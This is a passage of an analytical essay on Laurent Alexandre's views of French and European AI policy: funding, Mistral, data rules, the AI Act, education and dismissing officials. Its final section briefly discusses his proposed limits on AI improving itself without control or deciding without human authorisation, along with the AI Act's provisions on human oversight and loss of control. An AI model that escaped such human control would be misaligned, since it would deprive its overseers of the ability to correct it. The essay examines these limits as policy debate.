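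By that test the plan did badly. The state's average yearly commitments rose so little after 2022 that inflation would largely have absorbed the increase. Villani had promised nothing, since he did not control the budget, but his defence relied on later governments building on the start, which they mostly did not do for seven years.

Villani also wrote that France needed the will to go forward even more than money. Asked why France was behind, he listed its size, its difficulty in turning theory into products, its habit of working in separate specialities and its distrust of technological change. He added that France tended to cling to technologies it had mastered, such as the Minitel, a home terminal that led the world before the web. Alexandre could have agreed with most of this. The two men disagreed much less about why France lagged than about how to talk about it, and Villani thought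 France could catch up if it really wanted to.

### Ezratty's rival diagnosis

Ezratty was harder on the Villani report than Alexandre seems to have been that spring, but he thought the sum was respectable. He suggested comparing it with what other European governments were spending, since nobody could expect a state to match private giants. He also thought good projects in France generally found money anyway.

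He thought the real obstacle was the size and fragmentation of the home market. He wrote that it was almost impossible to create a world leader in digital technology without a large, homogeneous home market like the American or Chinese one, and that France was too small and Europe too fragmented. In his view the report ignored this, and by his count 113 of its 135 proposals concerned uses of AI and the market inside France. He wanted an industrial policy that helped companies sell abroad from the beginning, above all in the United States. He regarded public purchasing, one of the report's main tools, as a dangerous trap for start-ups because the French state is a difficult customer.

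On this view, another €10 billion would have bought more research for American companies to turn into products. This would explain why France had excellent researchers but hardly any large AI companies, which Alexandre's totals cannot explain. Villani partly agreed. He told parliament that China had built real competitors to GAFAM on a homogeneous and enthusiastic national market, where the state and companies had aligned interests.

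Alexandre had partly agreed too. Speaking to Miailhe in 2017, he blamed the lack of platforms and of a single European market for data, and did not mention the size of any AI budget. That argument is better than his later €100 billion argument, and much closer to Ezratty's.

At least one recent case counts against Ezratty's advice on public purchasing. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (June 2026) reported that France's domestic intelligence service was ending its contract with the American data company Palantir and had chosen the French firm ChapsVision. A start-up might well find the French state an exhausting customer, but an established firm can get a contract that it would have struggled to win on an open world market.

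### Mistral and the €109 billion

Three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded the AI company Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued it at €11.7 billion and put in €1.7 billion, more than the entire budget of the 2018 plan.

Alexandre told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that Mistral showed France's significant potential in research, and went straight on to complain about public salaries. Mistral is also relevant to a 2018 debate about the laboratories that Google, Facebook and others were opening in Paris. French researchers feared that these laboratories would swallow up public research, and Villani said the danger was real. Ezratty agreed that they would push up salaries, but expected them to attract capital and encourage local start-ups as well. Mistral's founders learned to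 build large models at such employers and then left to compete with them. One company doesn't make up for everyone who stayed at Google, but it does suggest that the loss of researchers to foreign companies is not always permanent.

Mistral doesn't fit Alexandre's theory that AI comes from huge consumer platforms, because it had no such platform when it built its first models. Neither did OpenAI before ChatGPT. Both relied heavily on text from the public web, but they could not do without computing power, which OpenAI got largely from Microsoft. So the rise of language models weakened Alexandre's argument about data but strengthened his argument about money. Villani mentioned the hardware gap to parliament almost in passing, but it now looks like one of the most important points he made there.

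The 2025 announcement should have pleased Alexandre, since Macron was promising slightly more than the €100 billion that had sounded absurd in 2018. Any comment he made on it is hard to find. De Pape, in *Laurent Alexandre*, interviewed him about a book on education that came out later that year, and introduced him as warning of Europe's irreversible marginalisation. That suggests he remained pessimistic after the announcement, but it doesn't show what he thought of the plan itself.

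According to the business magazine Managers, Macron compared the €109 billion with Stargate, the American plan to invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Stargate was more than four times larger in absolute terms. France was slightly ahead per inhabitant, with about €1,600 against €1,400, and ahead by more than two to one as a share of GDP. The comparison flatters France because Stargate was a single project, whereas the French total combined pledges from many investors. Macron also relied on relative size, although computing power is where absolute size matters most. Alexandre did the reverse when he compared Amazon with the CNRS.

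Ezratty was wrong on one point. The €109 billion showed that private investors could promise money on that scale even without French technology giants, because so many of them were foreign. Marc Ferracci, the industry minister, told the Assemblée nationale that the investments would create jobs and build French sovereignty. The jobs are plausible, but sovereignty is more doubtful, because a data centre near Paris owned by an Emirati fund can run American models. Hosting data centres does not by itself make France less of a digital colony in Alexandre's sense. Fortune (2025) described the talk on the sidelines of the summit as sobering and said Europe's status as an also-ran was painfully apparent.

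It was still unclear in 2026 what a leading French laboratory would cost. In *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA*, Gressani (2026) presented calculations from a plan called Prométhée, according to which France could still finance a laboratory at the frontier of AI. Costing something France might want to build is a more useful way to argue about money than comparing national totals. Macron has meanwhile taken up the comparison that Villani recommended in 2018. On 3 December 2026, he called on Europe as a whole to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l'Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l'IA* (2026).

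## What did he propose instead, and how sound are the proposals?

Alexandre always proposed reforms as well as money. In 2017 he agreed with Miailhe that his programme amounted to freeing the market in data and thoroughly changing education and training, and he wanted both across Europe. He has added several proposals since then. The table shows how much practical detail he gave for each in his interviews, speeches and essays.

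| Proposal | When he made it | Budget, law or timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Single European data market with looser rules | 2017 | None, though it would need EU legislation |
| European consumer platforms on the scale of GAFAM | 2017 | None |
| More research money and better pay | 2018–2024 | €100bn in a 2018 tweet, apparently with no period |
| As much research on teaching as on cancer | Around 2019 | A benchmark but no sum |
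| Overhaul of schools, universities and adult training | 2017–2023 | An hour of GPT-4 a day for children, starting as soon as possible |
| Self-teaching and very short courses | 2025–2026 | None |
| Leaders and officials who understand technology | 2017–2026 | None, though governments already have most of the powers |
| Limits on what AI may do | November 2026 | None |

### Data and platforms

Alexandre wanted Europe to let its companies collect billions of pieces of data, and to replace 28 national regimes with a single market. The data proposal follows from his account of how AI works, which holds that a continent can't have strong AI companies if it stops its companies from building and selling large databases.

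These are separate changes, and the GDPR partly made the second in 2018, when it replaced national laws with a single regulation. Le Soir's *Innovation technologique ou vie privée* defends the regulation but accepts that national authorities still apply it differently, that cross-border cases are complicated and that the paperwork is sometimes disproportionate for small firms. Alexandre therefore had good reason to complain about 28 versions of the CNIL.

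Looser rules are harder to defend. In *L'utilisateur, acteur de la régulation des données*, Falque-Pierrotin (2018) made the case for the GDPR as president of the CNIL. She described a crisis of confidence in digital technology, sustained by repeated security breaches, and presented the regulation as a way to put users back at the centre. If she was right, strict rules could even help companies, because people give more data to services they trust. That is plausible but hard to show, and plenty of people distrusted Facebook for years while continuing to use it.

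A stronger objection is that looser rules would also apply to Google and Meta, which already have the users. A 2022 article in the journal Annales des Mines noted that the data platforms have collected give them a definite advantage, and that competition regulators might want to open up those data. It also discussed the EU's newer laws, which put special duties on the largest platforms. Such measures could help a European start-up more than looser rules for everyone, although making Google share its data would create privacy problems.

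The European Commission has since moved some way towards Alexandre's position. In November 2025 it proposed delaying some of the AI Act's main obligations and changing the GDPR to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Cafetech's *Le RGPD sacrifié au profit de l'IA ?* describes the GDPR plans and mentions a recommendation to lighten documentation, registration and monitoring duties. American companies would also benefit from these changes.

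Alexandre also wanted European equivalents of GAFAM and told Miailhe that protectionism was not the right answer. Yet China, his main example of a successful rival to the United States, blocked Facebook and most of Google's services while its own platforms grew. South Korea suits his argument better, because Naver competed successfully with Google in search there without a ban on Google. Still, access to data was the only means he offered for creating such companies, and European social networks lost to Facebook years before the GDPR existed.

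The think tank Terra Nova's *Quelle souveraineté numérique ?* discusses two articles whose authors proposed a rival remedy. They agreed that France and Europe were far behind and called for a vigorous industrial policy on cloud computing, data and AI. Governments at least have experience with the purchasing and subsidies such a policy would involve, though they often handle them badly.

### Is the AI Act a gift to American firms?

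In his interview with the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre called the AI Act "an immense gift" to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. He argued that Europe would regulate and "castrate" its own innovators while America stayed in the lead.

But American companies must also obey the AI Act when they sell in Europe. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with the most computing power, and most of these were American when the law passed. In July 2025 Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which suggests it did not see the law as a benefit. Le Soir also describes large companies, notably American ones, constantly lobbying against the GDPR, which they see as a brake on AI.

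This doesn't settle the matter, because a law can cost every company something and still favour the largest. A company with hundreds of lawyers can pay compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. That same month, Mistral's chief executive was among the European business leaders who asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The French government had worried about this too, and in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. On this subject at least, French leaders were doing roughly what Alexandre wanted.

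Alexandre is probably right that the AI Act burdens small firms more than large ones, but "gift" is too strong. The gap with California was already very wide before the Act, and he himself had blamed it on a lack of platforms and low pay for researchers.

### Better pay and new leaders

Better pay for researchers is his least controversial proposal, since Villani also wanted to double starting salaries. Ezratty's objection still applies: American companies may be the ones to turn the extra research into products.

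In *Cognitive capitalism and the assault on democracy*, an essay from around 2019, Alexandre extended the argument to government. He wrote that only brilliant politicians could regulate AI, but that populist voters wanted lower pay for ministers and senior officials, which let the digital giants hire the best people. This makes sense for a technical official with an offer from Google, but less sense for ministers, because no raise that voters would tolerate could compete with Silicon Valley, and few people go into politics for the salary.

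His ideas about replacing leaders have become much more drastic. In 2017 he told Miailhe that a generational renewal was indispensable, apparently unsatisfied with the one France had just had. The country had elected a 39-year-old president, and about three quarters of the members of the new Assemblée nationale had not sat in the previous one.

By his interview with Colombain on 10 November 2026, Alexandre had moved from calling for renewal to calling for dismissals. He wants to replace ministers, prefects (who represent the state locally), ambassadors, rectors (who run education in the regions) and other senior officials with people who really understand AI and its economic, social and educational consequences.

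Much of this would be legally easy. A French government can remove prefects, ambassadors and rectors from their posts at any time, although they remain civil servants. A new president and prime minister who agreed with Alexandre could begin at the first cabinet meeting.

The hard part is deciding whom to remove. The French verb he used, *limoger*, goes back to 1914, when General Joffre relieved more than a hundred generals of their commands and the army assigned some of them to the region around Limoges. Joffre had at least seen how his generals fought, whereas nobody has comparable evidence of how well an ambassador understands AI.

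Alexandre himself once tested an audience by asking who used GPT-4. About a quarter did, according to *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*, the Fondation Patriots for Europe's proceedings of a June 2023 conference in Paris. He said that much of the political and economic elite did not understand the revolution that was starting, but that the RN was different because its president, Jordan Bardella, had raised his hand when asked who used GPT-4 every day. Bardella and other RN politicians belonged to the foundation that held the conference. Daily use is some evidence of understanding, but a prefect facing dismissal could quickly open an account just to pass such a test.

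A better test would be to give officials a real file from their own job, let them work on it with AI, and check whether they notice a serious mistake in the AI's answer. Examiners would need to update the test every few months. Without such a test, a minister could use "does not understand AI" as a pretext for removing anyone inconvenient. The state would also need replacements, and Alexandre himself says the people who understand AI best can earn ten times more at Google. Training existing officials would be slower but much easier to staff.

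### From better schools to no university

At the 2023 conference, Alexandre called for a complete overhaul of schools, universities and adult training, solely to prepare people for "the economy of ChatGPT". He said children should spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4 to learn to master it, and he called failing to train them a political crime.

The philosopher Olivier Rey, who was debating Alexandre, took the opposite view, that children learn to use AI well if their education first keeps them away from it. He cited technology-free schools in Silicon Valley, Chinese limits on screen time, and the Chinese and Vietnamese candidates he had examined for the École polytechnique, an elite engineering school. He said these candidates had overtaken the French because their countries had kept an old-fashioned education. However, candidates for Polytechnique are not a representative sample of Vietnamese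 children. Rey also argued that technological tools make the intellectually rich richer and the poor poorer.

Alexandre answered that Rey had misunderstood him. He wanted children to have a very good general education as well, with a lot of reading, because narrow specialists would not hold out against AI, and because technical knowledge now lasted less than five years on average. He also said people had greatly exaggerated the importance of the technology-free schools.

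So the two men differed mainly about when children should start using AI, and how. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school pupils GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but when the researchers took it away they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm. Alexandre specified an hour a day but not the kind of software, so his proposal could help or hurt pupils.

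In the essay from around 2019, he also wrote that education had never been shown to increase intellectual capacities, and that governments should invest as much in research on teaching methods as in the fight against cancer. The claim about education is wrong, or at least far too strong. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. The research proposal is still a good idea, and not absurdly expensive. France's cancer strategy had €1.74 billion for 2021–2025, or about €350 million a year, slightly more than the 2018 plan promised annually for AI.

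In 2017 he told Miailhe that education would not be enough to reduce intellectual inequality, and that people would also use technology to raise their abilities. But at the 2023 conference he said that enhancing brains with implants or choosing embryos for intelligence was not a viable solution for humanity.

His advice changed sharply in 2025 with *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), a book he wrote with the essayist Olivier Babeau. De Pape writes in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe* that Alexandre wants young people to teach themselves, take very short courses and learn to direct several AI systems together. Alexandre said universities had admitted people who were not clever or hard-working enough, and that if he were 18 he would immediately found a start-up. He was even blunter about medicine, telling students in What's Up Doc's *Les études de médecine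 ne servent à rien* (2025) not to enter medical school because they would lose ten years of their lives.

Some people in universities do discuss AI, although Alexandre was still complaining in November 2026 that university leaders ignored it. Collobert (2026), in *IA dans les universités*, reported a debate about how AI affects teaching and the future of higher education. Schnell (2026), in *L'université à l'épreuve des machines*, argued that universities had long treated finished texts as signs of learning and now had to develop and test students' judgement. That criticism is also severe, but it supports changing examinations and gives students no reason to leave.

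People with longer degrees are generally more likely to have jobs. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, studied people aged 26 and 27 who had obtained the highest qualification they attempted. In 2023, 92% of engineering and business school graduates in this group had jobs, as did 90% of those with a master's and 77% of those who had stopped after a general or technological baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school. Part of the gap probably reflects differences between those who continue studying and those who stop. The rate for the vocational baccalauréat was 87%, close to that for a master's, so a short education can work when it leads to a trade.

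Some evidence also supports Alexandre. Le Monde (2024) reported that the number of new master's graduates rose from 57,000 in 2005 to 140,000 in 2020, and that more of them were taking jobs below their qualifications. A degree that has lost some of its value may still be worth having. But most of the people in Insee's figures left education before ChatGPT could have affected their choices, so the figures can't refute a forecast about 2030.

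His advice changed in line with his forecasts. Around 2019 he thought saving democracy would take decades of work. In early 2024 he expected AI to overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days, and by November 2026 he expected it to surpass nearly everyone in 2027. A student who began a three-year degree in 2026 would finish after that. However, the forecast is just as bad for the short courses, because an AI that surpassed nearly everyone would also surpass self-taught people, possibly even at directing other AIs.

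Alexandre has not, however, told children to leave school. Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (2026) includes him in a discussion of how schools could use AI to relieve teachers of repetitive work and demand more of pupils. It is not obvious why universities couldn't do the same.

### The limits he wants on AI

In the November 2026 interview, Alexandre said that AI could, from a rational point of view, govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He wants humans to bar it from improving itself without control or making decisions without their authorisation.

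He hasn't explained who would enforce this. He told Miailhe in 2017 that competition between companies and states ruled out stopping AI research, and in 2024 he said he did not think anyone could slow AI down. He added that many of those calling for a moratorium had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. The same competition would push companies to let their systems improve themselves. A treaty is the obvious answer, and in 2017 he predicted that regulating AI would become a fundamental issue in international law, but he has not proposed the inspectors or penalties a treaty would need.

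The AI Act already contains weak versions of both limits. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice lists loss of human control as one of these risks. Alexandre may want strict rules for superintelligence and light ones for a start-up's database, which would be a coherent position. If so, he should object to particular parts of the AI Act, because when he dismisses the whole law he also dismisses the closest thing Europe has to the controls he wants.

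His limit on decisions also conflicts with his advice to companies. In 2023 he warned that a firm whose managers took three days over something GPT-5 could do in 12 seconds would inevitably go bankrupt. Having a person check every decision properly would bring back much of the delay, and 12 seconds isn't long enough for a proper check. The limit makes most sense for a few serious decisions where the person giving permission knows enough to refuse, such as whether to operate on a patient, which would normally be approved by someone who had gone to medical school.
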